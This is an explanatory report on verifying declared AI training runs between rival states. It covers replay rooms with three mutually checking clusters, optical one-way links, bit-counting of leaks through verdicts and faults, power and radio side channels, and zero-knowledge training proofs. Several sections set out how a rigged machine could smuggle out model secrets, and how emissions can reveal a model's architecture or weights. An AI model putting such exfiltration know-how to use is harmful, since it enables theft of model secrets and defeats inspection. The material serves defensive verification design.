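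A shared design doesn't prove that the finished device follows it, and the inspectors can't take apart a device that has measured a warhead, because it may still hold the recording. They can take apart identical copies instead. Suppose the host builds ten units, and the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take five of the others home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one unit, the inspectors have a 50 percent chance of dismantling it and a 10 percent chance of using it. Rigging more units lowers the host's chance of cheating undetected. With three rigged, the chance that the inspectors use one and dismantle neither of the other two is 5 percent. Seals on the chosen unit show whether anyone has opened it between the selection and the measurement.

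This method fails if a sabotaged unit looks normal when dismantled. Cankaya points to researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. The sabotage added no circuitry and left the layout unchanged, so inspectors who dismantled all ten units would probably miss it, even with an electron microscope.

According to Cankaya, nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, so a replay computer that both sides trust looks much less likely than a warhead detector they both trust. Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to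 build such a computer.

### Three clusters that must agree

In Cankaya's alternative, each side brings a computer it trusts, and nothing leaves the room unless the computers' results match. At least three small clusters sit inside the developer's site, with one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Their hardware and software come from different suppliers, and they connect to the outside only through a few guarded links.

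The commitments come from network taps, devices that hash the data entering and leaving the developer's AI servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a design for such a tap, a "Secure Gateway Device" that processes the captured traffic in a way both sides can trust. In Shavit's design, software built into each chip ties the developer's record to what its machines did. The taps would do the same without relying on the chips.

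An evaluation then works as follows:

1. The inspector picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice into the room over a one-way link.
2. The developer supplies the matching data and the settings needed to repeat the computation. All three clusters receive identical copies.
3. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation.
4. Each cluster runs the agreed tests for forbidden activity.
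5. The clusters compare their verdicts.
6. If the verdicts agree, the developer's equipment sends the result to both sides.

If the developer can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails outright. A result that doesn't match the record leads to an investigation, as in Shavit's procedure. If the clusters disagree with each other, no verdict leaves and the disagreement itself triggers an investigation. (Each disagreement can leak one bit, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on how many they will tolerate.)

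Because all the clusters must agree, each side has to trust only its own. The developer can't obtain a false pass unless the inspector's cluster also reports a pass, and the inspector can't smuggle a stolen setting out in the verdict unless the developer's cluster produces the same bits. If there were only two clusters, each side would blame the other's machine after a disagreement. A third cluster can't outvote the others, but its result suggests which machine is at fault.

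Requiring unanimity also lets either side block a verdict. A developer that expects to fail could make its own cluster disagree and blame a malfunction. The inspector might then suspect a violation but would have no finding. The agreed limit on disagreements would stop a developer from doing this often, but one hiding a single serious violation might need to do it only once.

### The parts that both sides can inspect

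Both sides have to trust the links that connect the clusters to each other and to the outside. Cankaya makes the critical parts out of glass and other simple optical components, which contain no programmable logic.

An optical splitter copies a signal. In the simplest type, the manufacturer fuses the cores of two glass fibers, so light entering through one leaves through both. Splitters deliver the same input to all three clusters, and they let the developer see exactly what the inspector's equipment sends out. Both sides can examine a splitter under a microscope. If a proper examination would destroy it, they can swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory. Glass keeps no record of the light that has passed through it, so splitters avoid the difficulty that nuclear inspectors have with used equipment.

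A one-way link, or data diode, lets the inspector send in its choice of hashes without getting anything back. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. An optical isolator between them blocks light traveling back toward the inspector. The developer can also put a splitter on each side of the isolator to check for light that shouldn't be there.

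The outgoing link is harder to secure, because even the word "pass" can carry a hidden message. A rigged transmitter could vary the timing of its light pulses or slightly change their color. In Cankaya's design, the developer's equipment converts the inspector's light signal to an electrical one and resends it with a different laser, which removes any changes in the color of the original light. The developer's equipment can also send the messages in batches or at random times, which removes any message hidden in the timing.

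But a dishonest developer could now change "fail" to "pass" on the way out. To prevent this, another splitter returns a copy of the re-sent signal to the inspector's device, which compares it with the original. Each side can then check the other's equipment without opening it.

### A fast machine without the answer

A state may struggle to build even one cluster it trusts, because a replay needs powerful AI chips, which the rival's companies may have designed. In the working paper, Cankaya deals with this by dividing each cluster into a small controller, called the instructor, and a fast machine, called the executor.

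The controller does only simple jobs, such as checking hashes and comparing results. Engineers can build it from an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures, and keep its logic simple enough to prove correct mathematically. The closest precedent is TrustGuard, a research design in which a small "sentry" re-checks a processor's calculations before any output leaves. Its logic took 3,543 lines of hardware code, according to Cankaya. TrustGuard's designers tested it in simulation and built a prototype of the sentry.

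The fast machine can use ordinary AI chips that nobody trusts. For a training replay, the controller would send it the inputs but withhold the recorded end point, so a rigged chip could not simply return the expected answer. The controller itself would then compare the machine's result with the recorded end point.

Withholding the answer protects the inspector against a chipmaker acting alone, but not against one that cooperates with the developer, as Cankaya's worst case allows. The developer prepares the inputs after training, when it already knows how every segment ends, so it could hide the answer in the last digits of the starting checkpoint, as Baker and colleagues' example of a faked calculation showed. A chip with a secret routine for reading those digits could then return a matching end point without doing the work.

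The controller could make this harder by randomly changing the last digits of the numbers in the checkpoint before passing it on. An honest replay would then differ a little more from the record, so the two sides would need a looser tolerance.

### Could two clusters share a flaw?

A thief on the inspector's side controls the inspector's cluster but has to break into the other two to get them to approve an output that contains stolen data. Suppose the thief has a 10 percent chance of breaking into each. If the two break-ins require unrelated flaws, the chance of succeeding at both is 1 percent. But if both clusters contain the same network chip, and the thief has a 5 percent chance of knowing a flaw in it, the overall risk is at least 5 percent, and adding a fourth cluster with the same chip would not lower that minimum.

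Cankaya accepts that the arrangement's security depends on avoiding shared weaknesses, and calls for independently sourced parts and as little common code as possible. A replay makes this difficult because all three clusters receive the same files and run the developer's training code. A file designed to exploit a bug in that code, or in a widely used software library, could affect all of them at once. Chips sold by different companies may also come from the same factory.

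Comparing the outputs of separate machines has some precedent. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft use several computers and act only on results that agree. This mainly protects against random breakdowns, which rarely affect every computer in the same way, whereas an enemy looks for a fault that does. Researchers have proposed similar designs against sabotaged chips, and Cankaya cites one called SAFER PATH, whose security depends on physically different processors. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip, so it did not test whether different hardware would stop an attack.

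The developer's custom kernels are another difficulty, because they run on only one type of chip. If the other clusters use different chips, someone has to rewrite the kernels, and the new versions will round numbers differently. If all the clusters use the developer's type of chip, they share its flaws. The best compromise may be to use the same fast machines everywhere and make the controllers as different as possible. A flaw in the fast machines could still spoil all three calculations in the same way, but a thief would have to defeat several unrelated controllers to get anything out through the verdict.

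### Do different chips give the same result?

The clusters don't need to calculate identical numbers if they output only a verdict. With the tolerance of 0.05 from the earlier example, the three clusters would all report a pass if they measured errors of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03. But near the limit, one cluster might measure 0.049 and another 0.051, and their disagreement would trigger an investigation although nobody had cheated. Adding an "unclear" verdict for borderline results would create the same problem at two new limits, one between "pass" and "unclear" and the other between "unclear" and "fail".

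Exact agreement would remove the difficulty. An earlier paper by Cankaya, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), shows that the seemingly random differences between GPU results come from rounding that software can predict and reproduce. A second machine doesn't have to use the same chips, provided that it adds the numbers in the same order and rounds them in the same way. To make this possible, Cankaya would have the developer record five things:

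- the model of the chip;
- the exact weights, in the number format used;
- how the developer divided the calculation among its chips;
- the versions of all software, including custom kernels;
- the number of examples the chips processed together each time.

Cankaya demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, but did not try to make the simulation fast. In a replay, a simulation ten times slower than the GPUs would need more than ten days for each segment, instead of the 25 hours a 72-GPU rack needs.

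*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the order of the arithmetic in advance on every machine. With 32-bit numbers, the results matched bit for bit on several NVIDIA GPUs. However, a developer would have to use this method during the original training, and 32-bit arithmetic is much slower than the 16-bit or 8-bit formats that large runs use. The matching chips also all came from one manufacturer.

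*Verde* also offers a way to settle disagreements when a customer gives the same job to several providers and trusts none of them. If their results differ, the providers compare records to find the first operation on which they disagree, and a referee recomputes that one operation. Arun and colleagues show that the customer gets the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest. The three clusters could use a similar procedure inside the room. A controller far too slow to replay a segment might still recompute a single operation, and could identify the faulty machine without anyone reading the developer's files.

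Cankaya's demonstration covered the use of a finished model. Training is harder to reproduce because thousands of chips combine their gradients at every step, and any rounding difference carries over to the next. The developer would also have to avoid any operation in which chips add their results in the order they happen to finish, because nobody can reconstruct that order later.

If a developer could meet these conditions, it would avoid disputes, and the inspector could also reduce the tolerance to zero. The developer could then no longer safely hide information in the last digits of a checkpoint. A starting checkpoint with altered digits would not match the end of the previous segment, so the developer would risk being caught whenever the inspector replayed that segment too.

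### What seals add

The clusters would stand idle in the developer's building much of the time, giving an intruder a chance to open them. Tamper-evident equipment is meant to leave a trace if that happens. A seal might carry a random pattern that nobody can reproduce, which the inspector photographs when applying the seal and again on each visit. Some chips contain a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing variations give it a distinctive set of responses. The inspector records some of these responses beforehand and can later check that nobody has swapped the chip for a copy.

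Both methods reveal tampering only after it has happened, which helps the inspector more than the developer. If the inspector finds a broken seal, they can discard every verdict since the last check and replay those segments. But by the time a developer finds a broken seal on its own cluster, the tampering may already have helped a thief get secrets out.

Cankaya uses seals only as an extra layer. To be sure a seal would work, the defender would have to know everything the attacker can do, but a state keeps its best methods secret and can practice on identical seals. Cankaya thinks seals are unlikely to protect reliably against the most capable states in the near future, if ever, and concludes that people, cameras or sensors have to watch the equipment for as long as it is in use.

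### Who guards the room

Cankaya sorts the precautions by how closely each thing needs watching:

- **Continuously:** who enters and leaves the data center and which devices they touch; radio signals and sound from the developer's servers; the cables of the inspector's equipment; the outer perimeter.
- **At random intervals:** the splitters and other optical parts; the inspector's sensors; the origin of each device; the seals.
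- **Never trusted, even after inspection:** any chip that the side relying on it did not make and assemble in its own country; any software that it did not write at home or verify mathematically.

The last rule limits who could take part. Few countries can make even a modest controller chip entirely at home, so the two rivals might have trouble finding an independent third party able to supply a cluster.

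The developer has an advantage because the inspector's cluster would spend months in its building, where it could try the kind of physical attack that broke Intel's and AMD's enclaves. The inspector therefore needs its own guards or sensors in the room. The developer won't want those sensors to record anything, so Cankaya proposes that they send only an alarm. The developer may also insist that each team of guards include people of different backgrounds who watch one another.

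Cankaya suggests that the room might need to hold only three server racks, which would make it far easier to guard than a data center. This matters because the inspector's programmable machines work there on weights and training data in readable form, so the developer can tolerate almost no leakage. Cankaya warns that even a few escaped bits could be serious.

But if every monitored data center had its own room, each room would be another place where the guarding could fail. Several sites could share one room, but the developer would then have to send its secret files out of the building, at least in encrypted form. Cankaya prefers a room at each site for protecting the developer's secrets, but leaves open which arrangement governments would accept.

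Cankaya also leaves open how to securely install and power the equipment. Installation may be the most awkward of these problems, since each side will want to be the last to check the machines before the doors close.

### What the pilots have tested

Two small projects are testing parts of such a system. One, Amodo's pilot, runs on the company's rack of H200 chips and combines network taps with DiFR, a statistical test of whether a declared model produced a given output. DiFR allows for rounding differences, so it doesn't need an exact match. But it checks the output of finished models, so a successful pilot would show little about replaying training.

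Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power measurements, the design of the taps and methods for wiping memory. One experiment particularly relevant to training tests whether the fastest links have enough light to spare for a splitter, which diverts part of the light from a cable. Cankaya says the result will determine whether inspectors can quickly and cheaply monitor the links between the chips, which carry the gradients during training. If they can't, the taps would have to surround the entire cluster used for a run.

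Lucid Computing's testbed is designed to find weaknesses. According to Amodo, a government-funded team of attackers has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This independence is valuable because Lucid has a commercial interest in the outcome. *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that the company raised $13 million in November to sell hardware-based evidence of where an AI model runs.

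Amodo's account of the two projects gives no results and describes no test of the central idea in Cankaya's design, in which clusters built by rivals check each other and a controller withholds the answer from the fast machine. Cankaya says the cross-checking in the proposed network tap still needs engineering tests and deliberate attempts to break it. The tap also needs a filter that removes hidden messages from network traffic, and nobody has yet built one with fixed rather than reprogrammable circuits.

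Two teams could run a first test of the central idea without putting any secrets at risk. Each would build a small cluster, using different parts from the other team's, and replay a segment of the training of an openly published model. Each team could then rig its own cluster to force a false pass or smuggle out a chosen piece of data, and see whether the other team noticed. Cankaya thinks engineers could quickly assemble most of the parts, except possibly the controllers, from ordinary commercial equipment.

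## What still leaks through the verdict and the equipment?

However well the two sides guard the replay room, secrets could still escape through the verdict, which has to leave the room, or through the machines' power use, radio waves and sound. Engineers compare such leaks by counting bits.

### How much a verdict can carry

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities someone can tell apart, so n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities.

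A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, and less if the inspector can guess the answer in advance. If p is the chance of a pass, the average information in a verdict is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail verdict reveals 1 bit on average if the inspector considers both results equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits if the inspector expects 99 percent of checks to pass. A cautious developer would still count each verdict as a full bit, because someone could rig a machine to fail checks.

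If each verdict carries at most one bit, 10,000 verdicts carry at most 10,000 bits, while a trillion 16-bit weights contain 16 trillion. An inspector who received 10,000 verdicts a year, and could learn one bit of the weights from each, would need 1.6 billion years to copy the model. The methods are much less safe, because 10,000 bits is 1,250 bytes, or about 200 words of plain text, which is enough for a list of optimizer settings and data proportions.

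### When a few bits are enough

Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. An inspector who could choose the questions might ask whether a model has more than 512 layers, then keep halving the range until one number was left.

An ordinary replay checks only whether a segment matches the record. But the inspector may also want to test the files in other ways, and a secret test that outputs "pass" or "fail" could reveal the answer to any yes-or-no question about the code. AI inspectors raise the same problem. Cankaya describes a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". With four possible answers, each reply carries up to two bits, so five replies could distinguish between the same 1,024 possibilities.

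Even the standard replay question reveals more if the inspector can repeat it with different tolerances. By checking whether the same segment passes at 0.05, then 0.025 and so on, the inspector could work out the distance between the two checkpoints almost exactly. The sides can prevent this by fixing the tolerance beforehand, but then they can't easily correct a tolerance that turns out to be wrong for an unusual segment.

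Reporting the distance itself is even riskier. A distance written as a 32-bit number can leak up to 32 bits, so the distances for 29 segments could leak up to 928 bits. A rigged program could hide a message in the last few digits of each distance, where it would look like rounding error.

A leak that small could expose a whole model if a thief already had an encrypted copy. Decrypting the copy might take only a 256-bit key, and a rigged machine that leaked one bit per verdict, at 29 verdicts a month, could send out the key in nine months. The developer can prevent this by using a new key for every inspection and destroying the old one. A month's verdicts would then reveal at most 29 bits of any key, leaving 2²²⁷ possibilities, far too many to search. Unlike most of these defenses, changing keys doesn't weaken the inspector's evidence.

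### The cost of limiting questions

The simplest protection against prying questions is to run only programs that both sides have read. The developer can then reject a test unrelated to the agreement, but the inspector gives up the advantage of secret tests.

The sides can also limit the number of checks, but the inspector will miss more violations. If a share p of the records is false, and checking a false record always exposes it, n random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares Cankaya's results for this formula with the most information the verdicts could leak.

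| Checks allowed | Maximum leak | Chance of detection if 1% of records are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 300 bits | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 3,000 bits | almost 100% | 95% |

If violations are a tenth as common, the inspector needs about ten times as many checks to detect them with the same confidence, and the possible leak grows by the same factor.

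### Messages hidden in an answer

The timing of a verdict can leak information. If a verdict could arrive at any second in a two-hour window, its timing could carry almost 13 bits in addition to the one bit in "pass" or "fail". Releasing all verdicts at a fixed time removes this channel, as long as any unfinished check waits for the next release. But it also delays verdicts, so with monthly releases a developer could continue a forbidden run for weeks after a check had exposed it.

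Timestamps pose a similar problem because nobody can confirm their last digits. The network taps in Cankaya's design therefore send hashes without timestamps, and each side records when the hashes arrive.

A fixed report format leaves less room for hidden messages. Cankaya suggests that the clusters could report a violation by repeating the hash of the suspicious data, which both sides already have. Identifying one of 29 segments this way reveals just under five bits of information. But a fixed format also prevents the clusters from sending an explanation when something unexpected happens.

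If the inspector needs to know the size of an error, the clusters can round it. For example, they could report only whether it was below 0.05, between 0.05 and 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.5, or higher. Each report would then carry two bits instead of 32, and 29 reports would carry 58 bits. But the inspector would miss a rise in errors from 0.01 to 0.04 during the run, which might be an early sign of tampering.

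Adding random noise to the distance also hides its last digits, but an inspector who could repeat the question 100 times could average the answers and reduce the noise to about a tenth of its original size. The clusters would also need to share a source of random numbers, or their outputs would disagree, and whoever controlled that source could hide a message in the noise. Rounding is safer because either side can check the result by repeating the calculation.

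### A budget for faults

A rigged machine can also send a message by failing to answer. In the three-cluster arrangement, the inspector's cluster could be rigged to read a secret and then disagree with the other clusters to signal a 1. The agreed limit on disagreements is meant to contain this leak. Cankaya, citing work by Yen and Joye, puts the leak at one bit per fault.

Faults can reveal more than one bit each if the inspector sees which checks failed. Suppose the agreement allows one fault in 29 checks. The fault could occur in any of the 29 or not at all, which makes 30 possibilities and can convey almost five bits. With 3,000 checks and a limit of eight failures, the pattern of failures could carry about 77 bits, far below the 3,000 bits possible without a limit.

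Releasing one verdict for the whole batch would reduce the leak to a single bit, but this is difficult because checks on honest records sometimes fail. If 0.1 percent of them fail, a batch of 3,000 will contain at least one failure 95 percent of the time, so the agreement would have to tolerate some failures. If it allowed up to eight, an honest developer would exceed the limit in only about 0.4 percent of batches. But a developer who had falsified 0.1 percent of the records would exceed it only about 15 percent of the time. If honest records never failed, the same 3,000 checks would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the fraud.

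More reliable equipment would help both sides, because with fewer accidental failures the developer could insist on a smaller fault budget without making the inspector ignore as many real warnings.

### What the power supply reveals

A chip's power use changes with the work it does, so a sensor on its power cable can reveal something about that work without access to the software. Inspectors may want such sensors to look for undeclared training, but the developer has to consider what else the sensors record.

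In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads. They could then distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models they had not used to develop the test. Training stood out mainly because the optimizer update at the end of each step causes a brief dip in power.

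In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by an H200 GPU for 23.4 hours and built a detector using only recordings of permitted work, which was a language model reading prompts, generating answers or sitting idle. The detector flagged anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

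These results are strong evidence that electrical current can reveal the type of work on a single chip. They are much weaker evidence about a large cluster, because Kimpson tested one GPU running one 168-million-parameter model, and the disguises were not designed to fool this detector. The method also depends on honest recordings of permitted work, which are used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to these recordings, the detector missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. It also raised no false alarms on permitted work, which could have alerted the inspector to the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the developer make the recordings, and later run known training to test whether the alarm still worked.

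In a replay, the inspector already knows that the chips are training, so the type of work is not secret, but the raw recording is more sensitive. Kimpson's equipment took about 200,000 readings per second at 16 bits each, or 16 million bits in five seconds. Most of those bits contain no information about the developer's methods, but a spy could get clues about the model's size from the timing of the training steps and the length of each optimizer update.

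The inspector needs only one bit from each window, alarm or no alarm. Baker and colleagues call for extensive vetting and restriction of such sensors. A sealed device that sends only an alarm would prevent the inspector from taking the recording home, but the inspector could not study an unexplained alarm or search old recordings for a new kind of disguise. Alarms need further study because an alarm in Kimpson's test means only that the work was undeclared, and non-AI programs also set it off. As a compromise, the developer could store the recordings on site and give the inspector their hashes, so that both sides could examine the recordings later in the replay room.

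A slower sensor would also collect less data. Gargiulo and Kulp found that keeping only one reading in 256 had little effect on their accuracy, so inspectors may not need the detail most useful to a spy.

Alarms would also need a fault budget. If Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours were typical, 1,000 monitored GPUs would produce about 114 false alarms an hour, and a few deliberate ones would be easy to hide among them.

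### Can emissions reveal the model itself?

In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered the architecture of neural networks from the radio waves that GPUs give off. They tested five consumer GPUs with an antenna small enough to hide in a backpack. They identified the number and type of layers with 97.6 percent accuracy, and details such as layer size with 94 percent accuracy. The method worked from up to six meters away. In a test on one GPU, a concrete wall reduced the accuracy for layer details only from 88.4 to 85.7 percent.

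A replay cluster would be a harder target than the finished models Xiao and colleagues studied, which ran on one chip. In a large cluster, many chips work on different parts of the model at once and their signals overlap, a problem the researchers leave for future work. Their analysis software also had to learn from examples first, and its accuracy in identifying layers fell to about 70 percent when those examples came from a different generation of GPU. Still, the architecture is a small secret that could be worth stealing even with a few errors.

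Weights are much harder to recover. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a two-layer network running on a small NVIDIA computer for robots by holding a probe close to its chip. They also studied an RTX 4090, a more powerful consumer GPU, from a meter away through glass while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Using 2 million recordings, they narrowed down the values of individual weights, but only by assuming they already knew seven weights neighboring each one. They conclude that the distant leak is real but not yet practical to exploit.

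Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, examined whether better measuring equipment would be enough to recover a complete model. They simulated a spy who could measure the signal without any noise. The spy needed 20,000 recordings to copy an 11-layer image network well enough to match its accuracy, and 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network. The number needed grew exponentially with the number of layers. With realistic noise, even the first layer required more than 10 million recordings. Deeper layers are harder to copy partly because information about the input fades as it passes through the network, so their signals vary less and reveal less about the weights.

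The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example is far larger than any of these networks, so its weights seem very unlikely to leak through emissions. A replay also offers some protection because its training data is secret, whereas Horvath and colleagues assume that the spy knows what data goes into the chip. A test in which the inspector supplies the questions would remove this protection, so the developer has good reason to limit how often the inspector can repeat such a test.

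Fine-tuning may be more exposed because developers often adapt an openly published model by training only a small set of additional weights. Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief would then need to recover only those weights.

### Shielding without blinding the inspector

All these studies measured accidental emissions. A rigged machine inside the replay room could do more damage, because it would already have the secrets in readable form and could send them out by varying its power use, radio emissions or sound. Cankaya considers radio and power lines the highest-capacity channels to watch.

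For the developer's ordinary servers, Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep hidden channels below a few thousand bits per second than to eliminate them. That limit would be far too loose for a replay room. At 1,000 bits per second, copying the 16 trillion bits of weights would take about 500 years, but a two-and-a-half-hour replay could leak 9 million bits, or over a megabyte, which is enough for a substantial amount of training code.

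The replay room therefore needs stronger shielding than the rest of the site. Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would stop the leak they measured at a distance. Power lines need filters, and Cankaya notes that workers mostly assemble and test the best available ones by hand. Relying on handmade filters would be a serious obstacle for a whole data center but should be manageable for a few racks.

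Shielding can also hide evidence from an inspector. Over 99 percent of the variation in one of Kimpson's training recordings came from changes slower than 20,000 cycles per second. A filter that smoothed out those changes would protect the developer's methods, but it would make a current sensor outside the room almost useless. The sensor would need to be on the chip's side of the filter, and only its alarm should leave the room.

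Radio jamming has a similar drawback because it can drown out a hidden transmitter that the guards are listening for. The jamming signal also has to be strong. A Wi-Fi router one meter from the GPU reduced Xiao and colleagues' accuracy in identifying layers only from 97.1 to 88.4 percent, and at two meters it made little difference. They warn that jamming the whole band they listened to could disrupt Wi-Fi.

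Another option is to run dummy calculations alongside the real ones. Xiao and colleagues say this can greatly slow the work. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four methods of hiding training, including mixing it with unnecessary inference, and found that they reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. At those rates, the two-and-a-half-hour replay would take between three and a half and eight hours. A cheating developer would also use dummy work to disguise a forbidden run, so the inspector would need the developer to declare it and commit to the programs beforehand.

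Horvath and colleagues suggest defending against a probe held close to the chip by masking, which mixes secret values with random numbers, or by shuffling the order of the calculations. Shuffling would weaken the replay, because it would change the rounding and force the inspector to accept a looser tolerance.

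## Could a cryptographic proof replace the replay?

A replay room needs guards, shielding and a fault budget because the developer's secrets are kept there next to a rival's equipment. With a zero-knowledge proof, those secrets could stay on the developer's computers. The developer would train the model, calculate a proof that it had followed the declared procedure, and send the inspector only the proof. The inspector could check it on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights, data or code.

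### What the proof would establish

The inspector starts with commitments to the code and settings C, the ordered data D, the starting weights W₀ and the final weights W₁. The developer then proves that it holds files that match these commitments and satisfy

W₁ = Train(C, D, W₀)

*ZKBoost* (2026) develops such proofs for a simpler kind of model built from decision trees, and sets three conditions for them. An honest developer must always be able to produce a valid proof, it must be impossible to produce one without matching data and weights, and the proof must reveal nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments. The last condition requires commitments that include secret random numbers, because plain hashes can be matched to known files.

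### Proving one training step

Take a model with a single weight, w = 3, which predicts by multiplying its input by w. The training example has the input x = 2 and the right answer t = 10, and the learning rate is 0.1. The model predicts p = 6, so its error is e = −4 and the gradient is g = −8. The step raises the weight to w′ = 3.8. The numbers satisfy four equations:

p = w·x
e = p − t
g = e·x
10w′ = 10w − g

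The developer commits to all seven numbers. It could prove the equations one at a time, but there is a shortcut. Subtract the right side of each equation from the left and call the results a₁ to a₄, which should all be zero. The inspector picks a random number r, and the developer proves that

a₁ + a₂r + a₃r² + a₄r³ = 0

This holds for every r if the step is honest, but for at most three values of r if any of the four results is not zero. Many proof systems choose r from about 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers, so a cheat has almost no chance of passing. Even with a trillion equations, the chance would be about 1 in 10⁶⁵. Random masks hide the seven numbers throughout.

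A real training step has far too many multiplications to handle this simply. Xia, Xu and Wang describe the usual tools in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of questions, so a sum of about a trillion terms takes 40 rounds. For functions that are awkward to write as additions and multiplications, such as exponentials, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

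To cover a whole run, the developer has to show that each step starts where the last one ended. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a way to combine the proofs of many steps into one short proof. That would stop a developer from joining segments of different runs, which a sampled replay can miss.

### What the inspector could still learn or miss

A proof of this kind would remove the need for the trusted cluster and the copies of the secret files inside it. The computers that calculate the proof would still give off radio waves and vary their power use, but they would be in the developer's own building with no rival hardware beside them.

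The statement being proved still discloses some information. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hides the training examples, gradients and optimizer states, but reveals hashes, budgets and whether the training followed an agreed policy. Some systems require the inspector to know the model's architecture. A proof of total compute and token count would reveal the number of active parameters, just as declaring those two figures would.

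A proof can't show where the data came from. If a developer trained on documents it stole from a customer and described them as licensed, it could still commit to the documents and prove every training step, because the proof covers the contents of the files and not their history. Disguised training data would also pass, as in a replay, unless the statement being proved included a test that detected it.

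Like a replay, a proof covers only the training that the developer declares. The developer could also invent a consistent record for a run that its cluster never performed, so an inspector who wants to know what particular chips were doing needs independent evidence, such as network taps. The inspector would then again need some equipment in the developer's data center.

Proofs also make it harder to use secret tests, because the developer has to know the test to compute the proof. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test's contents may be dangerous, for example if it measures a model's knowledge of biological weapons. A neutral data center could hide the test from the developer and the model from the inspector, while an ordinary zero-knowledge proof hides only the developer's information.

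### FlashProve and the falling cost of proofs

Researchers have made much more progress on proving inference than on proving training. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported in February that proofs were still thousands of times slower than running the model. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that the model produced a given response.

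Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly published model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that making the proofs took 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. One H100 could prove about 110 tokens per second, while the only earlier proof for the same model had taken 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. An ordinary processor took about 17 seconds to check a proof.

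FlashProve limits each request to 1,024 tokens (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). The training sequences in the worked example are four times that length.

Anthropic used the proof assistant Lean to establish the protocol's security. But it does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. No one has formally verified the program that generates the proofs. A bug in that program could leak the weights, though it should not let a false proof pass, because a separate program checks the proofs. Each proof is nearly 19 megabytes, so rigged software could hide a good deal of training code in the proof's random-looking numbers. A developer would therefore want to write or examine the proving software itself.

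Training would also remove one of FlashProve's main time savings. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights and can then reuse that commitment for about 16 million requests, but training changes the weights at every step. Repeating the commitment for each of the 500,000 steps in the worked example would take the same machine 37 years, even for a model less than half the size of the one in the example. Many machines could share the work, but the developer would still have to pay for all of it.

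### The largest training proofs so far

Of the systems in Xia and colleagues' survey, VeriLoRA has proved a training step for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. It covers LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute, leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step took between 122 and 249 seconds on an A100 GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Committing to the model took another 156 to 554 seconds.

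Proofs that cover updates to all the weights are much less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needed 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters. The trillion-parameter model in the worked example is about 100,000 times larger.

Nobody has shown that VeriLoRA's thousandfold overhead would hold for full training, but even if it did, proofs would be too slow for a frontier inspection. Replaying 100 steps of the worked example takes 1,000 H100s about two and a half hours, while proving those steps would take the same chips 104 days. Proving all 29 segments would take more than eight years.

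Proofs take a lot of computation mainly because AI chips are built for quick, rounded arithmetic on short numbers, while proof systems do exact arithmetic on numbers that can be 256 bits long. The developer also has to account for every intermediate result. Doing this for one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and the work fit on one 80 GB chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

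Existing systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed, because they first convert the model to a form without ordinary rounding. Over a long training run, the two calculations could produce different weights.

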